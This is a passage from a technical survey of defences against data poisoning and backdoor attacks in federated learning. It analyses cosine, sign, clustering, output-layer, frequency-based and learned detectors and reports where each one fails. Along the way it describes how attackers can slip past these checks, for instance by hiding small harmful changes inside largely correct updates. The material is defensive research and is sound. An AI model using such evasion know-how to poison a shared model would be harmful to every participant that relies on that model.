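Step 3 is necessary because cosine similarity ignores length. An update that points in the right direction has a cosine of 1 whether its length is normal or a thousand times too large. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues want because they expect most short updates to come from honest participants. N, the shortest update in the example, is an exception.

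Suppose the server's data are perfectly representative, so that *g₀* is (0.8, 0.4). M's cosine is negative, so its trust score is zero and the result is (0.74, 0.32), close to the honest average. If N replaces M, N gets a trust score of 0.50 and the result is (0.74, 0.22). The second weight then moves only 54% as far as it should. Plain averaging, which has no defence, gave (0.76, 0.24), so FLTrust does slightly worse here.

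The result depends heavily on the root dataset. If the server had collected it at a general hospital and its own update matched C's, (1.2, 0.0), D's trust score would fall to 0.20 and N's would rise to 0.83. The combined update would be (1.07, 0.10), and the second weight would move only a quarter as far as it should. Cao and colleagues say that FLTrust works as long as the root data do not differ too much from the overall training data. They also leave the server's own update out of the average, partly because a small root dataset may be unrepresentative.

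In return, the server doesn't need most participants to be honest. Cao and colleagues report a test error of 4% on a handwritten-digit task under every attack they tried, while an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%. They also prove a bound on the final model's error that holds for any number of attackers.

The proof assumes that the root data and every participant's data come from one distribution. It also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to root examples. With a million weights and 100 examples, that term is about 190 times the parameter that measures how much gradients vary, so the bound guarantees little for a network of realistic size.

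### Comparing participants with one another

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, avoid the need for server data by looking for a majority that points the same way. FLAME targets backdoors and has four steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of participants.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying densely together and marks the rest as outliers. The smallest group allowed is just over half of the participants, so only one group can form, and the server excludes everyone outside it.
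3. It takes the median length of all the updates and shortens any longer one to that length.
4. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise in proportion to the median length, to wash out whatever is left of a backdoor.

Earlier clustering defences always split participants into two groups and discarded the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues object that this removes honest participants when there is no attack. It can also fail when an attacker plants several backdoors at once, because some poisoned updates may share a group with honest ones. FLAME can instead treat each poisoned update as a separate outlier.

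In the two-weight example, N is closest in direction to C (cosine 0.83), and D is closest to B (0.61). A group loose enough to include D will therefore also include N. Pairwise comparison and the average of all participants both favour N because it leans towards the first weight, as do three of the four honest updates.

Because an attacker fully controls both the angle and the length of its update, Nguyen and colleagues don't expect to catch every backdoor by its angle. They use clustering only against updates with a large angular deviation and rely on shortening updates and adding noise for the rest. They prove how much noise is enough for linear models but rely on experiments for neural networks.

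FLAME's description refers to updates, but its printed algorithm compares complete local models, which are the global weights plus the update. All local models contain the same global weights, which makes them look alike. If the global weights in the example were (10, 10), the complete models of A and M would have a cosine of 0.98, although their updates point in exactly opposite directions. The length of an update would also affect the cosine again, since without the tripling it would be 0.997. *FLAIRS* (2023), a version of FLAME for specialised hardware, avoids both problems by computing the cosine from the differences between local and global models.

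*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adopts FLAME's clustering step with the same minimum group size, but first reduces the models to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which they vary most. The stated reason is that cosine similarity becomes less reliable when there are very many weights. The paper acknowledges that some malicious models may remain in the majority group.

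A short calculation shows what happens with many weights. Suppose each honest update is the sum of a common part and independent random noise, and the noise is *r* times as long as the common part. The cosine between two honest updates is then about

1 / (1 + *r*²).

For *r* = 1 this is 0.5, and for *r* = 3 it is 0.1. Honest updates to a large network can therefore look almost unrelated, and a threshold that suits one task or stage of training may exclude nearly every participant in another.

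### Counting signs

A coarser measure of direction keeps only the sign of each entry. SignGuard, the method in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), computes the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each update and filters out participants whose shares are unusual. According to the paper, SignGuard is the first method to use sign statistics for this purpose.

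In the example, A, B and D have only positive entries. C has one positive entry and one zero, N has one positive and one negative, and M has only negative entries. Sign is the only measurement so far on which D looks the same as A and B but N does not. With two weights, that is partly luck, but comparing signs also applies to larger models.

An update's direction can help detect the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts many weights slightly in a consistent direction. If the average honest change to each weight is small compared with the spread between participants, honest updates have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative entries. An update shifted down by one standard deviation in every weight is then negative in almost every entry, although its distance from the other updates looks normal.

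SignGuard's counts give the shares of positive and negative entries in an update, but not which entries are positive. If an update is half positive and half negative, reversing every sign leaves these shares unchanged, so the counts cannot be used to detect a reversal that cosine similarity would reveal.

AlignIns, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), measures how well the whole update agrees with the overall direction of training. It also checks how many of the update's largest entries have the same sign as most participants' entries for those weights. This second check is useful because a backdoor that barely alters the overall angle may still move a few important weights in the opposite direction from most participants' updates.

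The paper reports that AlignIns outperforms earlier defences against several advanced attacks. The sign check still relies on the majority, and its result depends on how many entries count as large. If the server checked only the largest entry in the two-weight example, N would pass, because its first weight is positive like the others'.

### Similarity as honesty and as coordination

The methods described so far place more trust in an update that points the same way as the others, or as the server's own. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which instead gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar, as do the later defences against colluders in the previous section. FoolsGold is designed to counter sybils, which are several participants under one attacker's control.

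FoolsGold doesn't assume a limit on the number of attackers or require extra data. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains that the method computes the cosine between every pair of participants, then applies a "pardoning" step to reduce false positives. It then rescales the scores so that the highest equals 1, because it assumes that at least one participant is honest. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, and storing the models used to compute the cosines takes a lot of memory.

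A simplified version shows the risk. Each participant's score is 1 minus its highest cosine with any other participant, rescaled so that the best score is 1. With N in the round, D scores 1.00, N 0.44, B 0.09, and A and C 0.05 each. The weighted average is (0.40, 0.54), so the first weight moves only half as far as it should, because the rule treats the three ordinary hospitals as sybils. If M, a lone attacker, takes part instead of N, it gets the highest score because no other update points in a similar direction.

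Each interpretation therefore depends on an assumption about the honest participants:

- Similarity indicates honesty if honest participants have much the same data and outnumber the attackers, and if the attackers' aim pulls their updates in another direction.
- Similarity indicates coordination if several attackers share an aim and honest participants' data are varied enough that no two honest updates are as close as the attackers' are.

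The server can't see the data, so it can't check which assumption holds. Both can also fail in the same federation. If many similar hospitals train alongside a few unusual clinics, a rule that favours similar updates could exclude the clinics, while a rule that penalises similarity could exclude the hospitals. *PRODIGY* penalises both distance and suspicious closeness, but it still needs a criterion for when closeness is suspicious.

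*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026), a defence against backdoors, uses similarity between updates as a sign of coordination. The server takes the changes to each model's final layer, reduces them to two dimensions with PCA and divides the participants into two clusters. It then computes the average cosine similarity within each cluster and marks the more uniform cluster as potentially malicious. It doesn't simply mark the smaller cluster, because the attackers may not be in it. A separate check compares each participant's update with its past ones.

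The method was tested with 20 participants, half of whom took part in each round. The attackers added a small plus sign to pictures of one class and relabelled them, for example from dog to horse. The table gives the attack success rate when 30% of participants were malicious.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 77.5% | 52% |
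| FoolsGold | 39.5% | 71.3% | 43% |
| STAR-FL | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7% |

STAR-FL's results are much better than FoolsGold's, but they are weak evidence for the clustering rule, because STAR-FL has a second defense. For each weight, the server also adds up the signs of the accepted updates, and if the total is close to zero, it moves that weight in the opposite direction from the average. With 10% of participants malicious, this step alone limited attack success to 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, while clustering alone limited it to 2.0% and 4.6%. Since each part of the method was nearly enough on its own, the combined result is little help in judging whether the more uniform cluster contained the attackers.

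With two attackers among 20 participants and ten taking part in each round, both attackers are present in about 24% of rounds. In the other rounds, at most one attacker is present, so no two attackers can resemble each other, but the server still marks one of the clusters.

The reasoning also fits the tests poorly. Tabassum and Wu expect honest updates to vary because honest participants have diverse data, but in the main tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, all participants' data came from the same distribution. When they made the data uneven, they also changed the method to allow more than two clusters, to avoid excluding honest participants. On Fashion-MNIST with 30% of participants malicious, the attack success rate rose from 9.1% with moderately uneven data to 20.1% with more uneven data, and main-task accuracy fell from 88% to 79%.

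The full method also makes the model less accurate for honest participants. With 10% of participants malicious on CIFAR-10, adding the sign step to the two filters lowered main-task accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures of dogs, the class under attack, fell from 63.8% to 57.7%.

### Small harmful parts

Cosine similarity reduces a million or more changes to one number, so a small harmful part can disappear in it. Suppose an update consists of an honest part and a harmful part at right angles to it, with the harmful part *t* times as long. Its cosine with the honest part is

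1 / √(1 + *t*²).

For *t* = 0.1, the cosine is 0.995. A server that accepts A, whose cosine with the honest average is 0.96, would also accept an update whose harmful part is more than a quarter as long as its honest part.

In a large network, a change with only a tenth of the update's length can still alter a few weights by a lot. In the CIFAR-10 network of 1,310,922 weights from the previous section, it could change 100 weights by about 11 times the size of a typical entry each. A backdoor may need only such a concentrated change, because it affects only inputs with the trigger.

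Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, make the same criticism of cosine similarity computed over whole models. Their CIFAR-10 tests had ten participants, two of whom relabelled dogs as cats. Over the last 30 of 50 rounds, the attack succeeded 50.8% of the time under FLTrust and 47.1% under plain averaging. FLTrust also had the highest main-task accuracy of the methods compared, 62.4%, so the model seemed to be working well. On images of steel defects, with labels swapped in both directions, the attack succeeded 58.9% of the time under FLTrust and 40.8% under plain averaging.

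These tests come from the developers of a competing method and used small networks, but the results agree with the arithmetic. Most of what the two attackers taught the model was correct, so their update pointed mostly in the right direction, which gave FLTrust little basis for reducing their weight.

Che and colleagues also object that similarity rewards conformity, because a participant with rare but valid data produces a divergent update and loses influence or payment for it. Their own first filter is open to the same objection, since it excludes any participant whose update has a negative cosine with the average of all participants' updates. They regard a negative value as a reliable sign of malice, but an honest participant with unusual data can also produce one.

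### Direction late in training

Che and colleagues argue that direction stops being useful as the model nears convergence, a problem they call late-stage failure. Updates shrink towards zero and their average becomes random noise, so the cosine similarity between an honest participant's update and the average is as likely to be negative as positive. An attacker who imitates that noise would then be indistinguishable from the other participants.

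Nguyen and colleagues measured honest updates on three datasets and found that they became shorter in later rounds. But shrinking alone doesn't affect cosine similarity, which ignores length. Direction loses its value for detecting poisoned updates only if the part that honest updates share shrinks faster than the noise.

Che and colleagues assume that this happens completely, so that honest updates late in training are random and average to zero. Even then, the cosine would usually be positive, because they compare each participant with an average that includes the participant's own update. For *K* independent random updates of equal length in a large model, each one's cosine with the average is about 1/√*K*. With ten participants that is 0.32, so almost no cosines would be negative. The filter would therefore accept almost everyone instead of excluding participants at random, which would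 still make it useless.

A faint common direction would also remain measurable for a long time, even if the noise were larger. If the noise is ten times as long as the common part, two honest updates have a cosine of about 0.01, whereas independent random vectors with 1.3 million entries have cosines of only about 0.001 by chance. Real updates are less random than this, so the true margin is smaller.

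The argument also requires an attacker whose update looks like pure noise but still does harm. The model learns nothing from a truly random update. To keep a backdoor in place, attackers have to push the model in a particular direction. If two attackers do this while honest updates are nearly unrelated, the similarity between their updates may make them easier to detect. FoolsGold was designed for this situation, but in a backdoor test by Che and colleagues it barely reduced attack success, from 23.4% under plain averaging to 23.0%.

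When data are uneven, participants may still pull the shared model towards their own data even after it is as good as it will get for all of them together. These pulls cancel in the average, but they are not random. The children's clinic would keep pushing the second weight up while the general hospitals pushed it down, and the clinic's cosine with the average could be low or negative in every round. Late in training, a direction check may therefore produce more false positives even where it can still detect attackers.

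Che and colleagues didn't report any cosines from late rounds. They plotted updates from rounds 5 and 45 with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. The malicious updates were separate from the honest ones in round 5 but overlapped with them in round 45. Such plots can distort distances, so updates that overlap on the plane may still be separate in the full set of weights.

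They also point to the attack's success rate after round 20. It averaged 47.1% under plain averaging and 42.0% under Multi-Krum, which measures distance rather than direction. A variant of their own method that used only statistical filters lowered the rate to 33.1% over the same rounds. The full method lowered it to 18.8% by also using each participant's reported training loss, which the server cannot verify.

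## Which parameters changed: the output layer, frequency components and learned detectors

Length, distance and direction combine changes across the whole network, so a harmful change to a few weights can have little effect on these measures. A server that knows which parameters matter can check only those. The easiest parameters to interpret are in the output layer, the last layer of a classifier, which has one neuron for each class. FoolsGold compared participants on this layer, and some later defences use only two of its neurons.

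### How the output layer reveals the labels

Each output neuron *i* takes the activations *h* of the layer before it and computes a score, *zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*. The bias *bᵢ* is a constant that the neuron adds whatever the input. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + …).

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Inserting the softmax formula gives

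loss = −*z*(label) + log(exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + …).

If *zᵢ* rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate *pᵢ*. The first term falls at the rate 1 if *i* is the labelled class and otherwise stays the same. Raising *bᵢ* raises *zᵢ* by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is *pᵢ* − 1 for the labelled class and *pᵢ* for every other class. Averaged over all of a participant's examples, this becomes

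gradient of *bᵢ* = (mean predicted probability of class *i*) − (share of examples labelled *i*).

If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and half of a participant's labels are in class 7, the gradient for the class 7 bias is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Training moves against the gradient, so this bias goes up. If the other labels are spread evenly over the remaining nine classes, each of their biases has a gradient of about +0.04 and goes down a little. A server that knows the learning rate can reverse the calculation to estimate how many of the participant's labels are in each class.

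The formula is exact for one step on all the data. Over many steps the predictions change, and optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's steps separately, so the formula is only approximate for a real update.

The biases depend on how often each label occurs, but not on whether the labels are right. Suppose an honest participant has 1,000 images, of which 500 really belong to class 7 and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes. An attacker starts with 100 images of each class and relabels 400 of them as class 7, taken equally from the other nine classes. Both participants then have 500 labels in class 7 and about 56 in each other class, and their first bias gradients match in all ten entries. The gradients of the weights *wᵢ* also depend on the activations, and therefore on the images, but an untrained network's activations don't yet distinguish the classes well.

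Later in training, a good model recognises the honest participant's images of class 7, so its mean prediction for that class rises to about 0.5 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The attacker's 400 relabelled images still look like their true classes, so the model predicts class 7 almost only for the 100 genuine images, a tenth of the attacker's data. The mean prediction is therefore about 0.1, and the gradient stays near 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. This makes a persistent gap between labels and predictions better evidence of false labels than an unusual mix of labels.

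This evidence can still fail in two ways. If the global model learns the false labels, the attacker's gradient shrinks too. An honest participant can also have many examples of a class that the model hasn't learned. If 30% of patients at the children's clinic have a rare disease and the model gives it an average probability of 2%, the gradient is −0.28, and a server looking for false labels would suspect the clinic.

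### Auror's indicative parameters

*Auror* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) uses the participants' uploaded values to choose which parameters to examine. For each parameter, the server divides these values into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each value to the nearest of *k* centres. If the two centres are far apart, the server treats the parameter as indicative. It labels a participant malicious if that participant falls into the smaller cluster for most of the indicative parameters.

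This assumes that honest participants are in the majority and have similar data. In the example above, the bias for class 7 would separate the attacker from most of the federation, but it would also separate the honest participant with 500 images of class 7.

Recent results for Auror are poor. In *GradCAM-AE*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it with 18 honest devices and two attackers who altered their weights directly while staying close to the honest models. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, Auror caught 1.5% of the attackers and classified 73.6% of all devices correctly. Flagging no devices at all would have classified 90% correctly. By these figures, Auror wrongly flagged about three honest devices in an average round.

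It's unclear how far these results apply to the original method. Zheng and colleagues measured an average running time of 36 seconds for Auror, while the *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, which accompanies a 2025 paper on another detector, reports 12 hours for 20 models. This large gap suggests that the two groups implemented different versions. Zheng and colleagues describe the method as clustering whole updates, which is far faster than clustering a million or more parameters one at a time.

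### DeepSight's update energy

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, designed a defence against backdoors that measures how an update's changes are distributed over the output neurons. The energy of neuron *i* is the total size of the changes to its bias and weights:

*Eᵢ* = |Δ*bᵢ*| + |Δ*wᵢ₁*| + |Δ*wᵢ₂*| + …

The server squares the energies and divides each by the sum of the squares:

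*Cᵢ* = *Eᵢ²* / (*E₁²* + *E₂²* + …).

These normalised energies add up to 1. They don't change if an attacker makes the whole update longer or shorter.

The second signal, threshold exceedings, is the number of classes whose normalised energy is above

max(0.01, 1/*P*) · (the participant's largest *Cᵢ*),

where *P* is the number of classes. A low count means that training concentrated on few classes, which Rieger and colleagues expect of a participant planting a backdoor. The server marks a participant as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median.

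Using only the biases, the participant with half its labels in class 7 has energies in the ratio 0.4 for that class to 0.044 for each other class. After squaring and normalising, these become 0.90 and 0.011. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the count is one. A participant with equal numbers of examples from five classes and none from the other five has gradients of −0.1 for the first five and +0.1 for the rest. All ten of its normalised energies are therefore 0.1, the threshold is 0.01 and the count is ten. If most participants resemble this one, the server marks anyone with a count of five or less, including the participant with many images of class 7, whether its labels are true or false.

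DeepSight combines this count with clustering before excluding anyone. It groups participants by their normalised energies, the direction of their output biases and a comparison of their models' outputs, and it rejects a group if at least a third of its members are suspicious. This protects an honest participant with few classes only if the clustering puts it with more typical participants. The energies leave out the sign of each change, so they are the same whether an update makes a class more or less likely.

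### Label flipping and its two neurons

An attacker who relabels one class as another alters the updates to two output neurons. For example, a vehicle's camera images might show six kinds of road surface in equal numbers. If its owner relabels all the images of standing water as dry road, the share of "dry" labels rises from one sixth to one third, and that of "water" labels falls to zero. A well-trained model still assigns each class an average probability of one sixth, so the bias gradient is −0.17 for "dry", +0.17 for "water" and about zero for the others.

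*LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this pattern. The server adds up the size of the changes at each output neuron across all participants and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely source and target of the relabelling. It then clusters the participants with k-means, using only the parameters of those two neurons, and treats the denser cluster as more suspicious because attackers share an aim.

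Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, developed the idea further for vehicles that learn to classify road conditions. They score each output neuron as

*Sᵢ* = (sum of the lengths of all participants' changes at neuron *i*) · (1 + *Iᵢ*),

where *Iᵢ* is 1 minus the average cosine between each participant's change at that neuron and the mean change. A neuron scores highly if participants change it a lot and disagree about the direction. The server selects the two highest-scoring neurons and divides the participants with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives each participant a probability of belonging to each. It discards the denser cluster.

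FedTrident also keeps a rating for every vehicle, starting at 0.8. A good result adds 0.05, and consecutive bad results subtract 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and so on. Three bad results in a row therefore bring a new vehicle's rating to zero, and the server permanently excludes that vehicle. The server then subtracts a share of the vehicle's accumulated updates from the global model.

The tests covered three tasks and six networks, and simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each round. With no defence, the attack raised the average share of hazardous-class images classified as the attackers' target class from 5.2% to about 41%. With FedTrident, the share was 3.4%. In a harder test with 27 classes, it averaged 0.6% with FedTrident and 10.2% with the best earlier method. Changing the target partway through training made little difference, because the server identifies the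 two neurons afresh in every round. When attackers relabelled water as "wet" for ten rounds and then as "dry" for 50, the attack's success rate was 2.9%.

Much of this success comes from the rating and the subtraction. In the road-friction task with the ResNet-18 network, attack success was 14.0% with clustering alone, 3.8% once the server also excluded vehicles, and 1.7% once it also subtracted their past updates. The output layer therefore provided good evidence over several rounds, but judging by it in single rounds missed enough attackers to leave substantial damage.

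The subtraction may also overcorrect. On average, the model under FedTrident correctly classified 81.1% of images from the class under attack, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without an attack. Removing updates that pushed "water" towards "dry" probably makes the model more likely to predict "water" than training without an attack would. Total accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.1% compared with 80.3% without an attack.

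Like STAR-FL, FedTrident marks one of two clusters as malicious even in a round without attackers, so it may discard honest vehicles with similar data. The paper's four measures all evaluate the global model, so none counts the honest vehicles the server excluded.

The data were also less uneven than in many other tests. Researchers often simulate uneven data by drawing class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower value of the parameter α makes the shares more uneven. Liu and Papadimitratos tested values down to 1.0. If each vehicle's shares of six classes were drawn with α at 1.0, they would average 17%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With α at 0.1, a common setting elsewhere, the standard deviation would be 29 points, and many honest vehicles would have almost no examples of some classes.

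### Changes that the output layer does not register

In a ResNet-18 with the standard 512 final features, the two output neurons that FedTrident examines hold only 1,026 of about 11 million parameters. Examining so few parameters helps when false labels change these two neurons most, as in label flipping. But a backdoor can also work through earlier layers, by giving images with the trigger the same internal features as the target class. The output neurons then need little change, so measurements of them show little sign of the attack.

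A small amount of poisoning is also hard to detect. With ten classes and a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, an honest participant's share of any one class has a standard deviation of nine percentage points. If an attacker poisons 4% of its images, any class's share changes by at most four points. Early in training, before the model's predictions follow each participant's mix of classes, ordinary differences between participants easily hide a shift of that size.

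### Keeping the low frequencies

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *FreqFed*, use the whole model but summarise it differently. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, the calculation that JPEG uses to compress pictures, to each participant's weights. For *d* weights *u₀*, *u₁* and so on, coefficient *k* is, apart from a scaling factor,

the sum over *j* of *uⱼ* · cos(π(*j* + ½)*k* / *d*).

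Low values of *k* capture patterns that change slowly from one weight to the next, and high values capture rapid alternation. The server keeps only the low frequencies, uses them to cluster the participants, and averages the models in the largest cluster.

With four weights, the change (1, 1, 1, 1) lies entirely in the lowest frequency. The change (1, −1, 1, −1) has the same length, but only 15% of its squared length lies in the two lowest of the four frequencies. A server that keeps only those two frequencies therefore captures all of the first change but misses most of the second.

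The transform could help detect the slight but consistent shifts described in *A Little Is Enough*. If a server keeps 1% of the frequencies, a uniform shift retains its full length while independent noise shrinks to a tenth, so the shift stands out ten times as clearly. This assumes that honest weights vary independently and by similar amounts, which is only roughly true of real networks.

Filtering barely helps detect a large change to a single weight. Such a change spreads about equally over all frequencies, so discarding 99% of them shrinks it about as much as it shrinks the noise.

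Which changes count as low-frequency also depends partly on the order of the weights. Neighbouring pixels in a picture usually resemble each other, but the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons along with their connections changes the frequencies but not the network's behaviour. The server can still compare participants because they all start from the same global model. DnC's spectral projection, by contrast, computes the direction to examine from the updates themselves.

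Liu and Papadimitratos describe FreqFed as effective against backdoors and untargeted attacks, but too dependent on assumed frequency patterns and model structures. They consider it unsuited to label flipping, though they didn't include FreqFed in their comparison.

### Sibai: learning from known attacks

The methods so far rely on people to define what a poisoned update looks like, but a server can instead train a second model to detect one. Sibai trains its detector on examples of honest and poisoned models. It cuts each model into slices, compresses every slice with PCA and adds the slice's Euclidean and cosine distances from the global model. Twin networks then turn each of two models into a list of 512 numbers, and a small decision network uses the distance between the lists to predict whether one of the models is malicious.

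Its training examples came from 520 simulated federations on CIFAR-10, with 5,720 honest and 4,145 malicious models. There were five attacks. One assigned random wrong labels, and the other four planted backdoors:

- a coloured square in the corner of the picture
- faint noise over the whole picture
- mislabelled aeroplanes of one airline
- mislabelled cars in front of a striped background

Adaptive attackers had also trained some of the malicious models to stay close to honest ones in Euclidean or cosine distance. Sibai's developers removed malicious models whose own backdoor success was below 45%, so the detector learned mainly from attacks that worked locally.

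The tests used new federations but the same five attacks. With moderately uneven data, Sibai missed one of 90 malicious models and flagged no honest ones. Other tests varied how strongly attackers imitated honest models, over nine settings. Sibai caught all 810 malicious models when half of each attacker's data was poisoned, but missed 22 of 810 when the poisoned share was smaller.

Almost all of these misses came from combinations that weren't in the training set. The adaptive attackers in training poisoned 40% or 50% of their data and used only one strength of imitation, while backdoor attackers in the harder tests poisoned between 4% and 16%. Sibai therefore generalised well to other strengths of the attacks it was trained on, but less reliably when attackers combined imitation with light poisoning. The tests also shared a random seed, so the 810 models are not independent trials.

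Most of the missed attackers did little harm. Attack success stayed below 6%, except for the aeroplane backdoor, which scores 19% even when Sibai detects every attacker. But in the worst case, when Sibai missed two of nine attackers, main-task accuracy fell by 9.3%. The tests don't show how Sibai would handle attacks other than the five kinds tested.

Training the detector took almost 24 hours, but checking 20 models takes about five seconds. The PCA step depends on the shape of each layer, so a server with a different network would presumably have to simulate new federations and retrain the detector.

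### Learning what normal models look like

A detector can avoid depending on known attacks by learning only from honest models. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a server that trains a reference model on public data and records its activations near the output. A one-class support vector machine, called the auditor, then learns a boundary around these activations and treats anything outside it as abnormal.

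The server then runs each uploaded model on held-out public data and calculates the percentage of activation records that the auditor flags as abnormal. Suppose the auditor flags 5% of the reference model's records on its training data and 7% on the held-out data. The server adds the 2-point difference to the 7% and excludes any participant with more than 9% of records flagged.

Raza and colleagues considered eight attacks, including swapped labels, reversed signs and added noise, none of which the auditor was trained on. They applied the method to heart recordings and physical activity data and reported better detection than earlier methods. But the public dataset must contain every class, and the auditor may classify a model from the children's clinic as abnormal just because the clinic's patients differ from the people in that dataset.

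Zheng and colleagues' own method, GradCAM-AE, needs no examples of attacks and no trusted reference model. It learns from the uploaded models themselves, and repeats this in every round:

1. The server runs each uploaded model on the same test image.
2. For each model it computes a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the score for a class. This technique is called GradCAM. It weights the patterns found by the last convolutional layer according to how strongly they affect the score.
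3. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the heat maps of all participants.
4. It flags a participant if the error in reconstructing its heat map exceeds the mean error by more than a set number of standard deviations.

Every three rounds, the server uses a vote over the recent results to decide which participants to remove.

When two of 20 devices were attackers, GradCAM-AE detected every attacker on two datasets with two networks, whether the data were split evenly or moderately unevenly among the devices. At most about 6% of its detections were false. It also detected at least 98.5% of the attackers in two other kinds of untargeted attack.

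It may not do as well elsewhere. The autoencoder trains on malicious heat maps as well as honest ones, so its reconstruction errors are useful only if it learns the honest ones better. Each round, it trains on 20 heat maps, each shown 200 times. Zheng and colleagues count these as 4,000 maps and argue that overfitting is therefore not a problem, but the repeats add no new data. An autoencoder that fitted all 20 maps closely would reconstruct the attackers' maps well too.

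The threshold also depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose all attackers have the same high error and all honest devices have the same low one. With two attackers among 20 devices, the attackers' error is three standard deviations above the mean. With eight, it is only 1.2, because the additional attackers raise the mean and the spread. A threshold low enough to catch all eight would flag about 11% of honest devices in a round without attackers, if honest errors follow a normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues chose the number of standard deviations by experiment. With eight attackers, accuracy was at most 7.6 points lower than with two.

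When the data were very uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the global model reached 60% accuracy, compared with 83% at 0.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker detection, though such uneven data would lower accuracy even without attackers.

All of these tests used untargeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues expect backdoors to distort the heat maps too, but leave testing this to later work. But a model with a backdoor handles ordinary images normally, so its heat maps for those images may also look normal.

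## How the uploaded model behaves on inputs

A participant uploads a working model, so the server can run it and examine the outputs. SafeFL and GradCAM-AE, described above, do this. What the server can learn depends on whether it has labelled examples, unlabelled examples or only random numbers to use as inputs.

### Change in loss on labelled data

With labelled examples, the server can apply one update to the global model and measure whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, turned this into a score. For an update *u* it is

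score(*u*) = *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w* + *u*) − ρ‖*u*‖²,

where *L* is the average loss on a few examples held by the server and ρ sets a penalty for long updates. The server discards the *b* participants with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The number *b* must be at least the number of attackers, but the method needs only one honest participant, because it doesn't compare participants with a majority.

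The server draws new examples after the updates arrive, so attackers can't fit their updates to them. Xie and colleagues used four examples per round in their experiments with 20 participants, though in theory one is enough. The method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of participants, while Krum's grows with the square of that number.

The proof assumes that the loss on the server's examples equals, on average, the loss on everyone's data. Xie and colleagues extend the proof to participants with different data, but they still assume that the server holds the complete dataset, as when a project distributes parts of its data to volunteers' computers. A server in federated learning doesn't have the complete dataset. The extended guarantee also includes an error term proportional to the share of participants discarded, and more training doesn't remove it.

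Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposed measuring what an update does to the combined model instead. The server combines the updates once with participant *i* and once without:

impact of *i* = *L*(combined model with *i*) − *L*(combined model without *i*).

Loss-based rejection and error-based rejection both remove the participants with the largest impacts, and the number removed equals the assumed number of attackers. Loss-based rejection measures impact using the loss, and error-based rejection uses the share of validation examples that the model gets wrong.

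The two-weight example shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose the loss on the server's data is the squared distance between the change to the model and the best possible change. If the server's data are perfectly representative, the best change is the honest average, (0.8, 0.4). If the data come only from a general hospital like A, the best change is A's update, (1.0, 0.2).

| Update | Fall in loss when applied alone, representative data | Impact on the average, representative data | Impact on the average, general-hospital data |
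|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | −0.005 | −0.033 |
| B | 0.80 | −0.015 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.48 | −0.005 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.08 | −0.105 | 0.027 |
| N | 0.12 | 0.027 | −0.021 |

Applied alone, D lowers the loss less than N does, and the length penalty widens the gap because D's update is longer. If Zeno discards one participant, it therefore discards D, the children's clinic, and keeps N, the attacker, as Multi-Krum did. Measuring each update's impact on the average correctly distinguishes the two. The combined model gets worse without D, which balances the other hospitals, and better without N. But if the data comes only from a general hospital, D has the largest impact and the server removes it.

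Both methods easily catch the crude attacker M because its update raises the loss by 14.64. Fang and colleagues found that their rejection rules worked against some but not all of their own attacks.

These rules require the server to guess the number of attackers. *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues, 2020) avoids this. The server measures each local model's accuracy on a validation set and computes how far it falls short of the most accurate model. It assumes that these shortfalls follow an exponential distribution and excludes outliers, meaning participants whose shortfall is at least 3.03 times the average.

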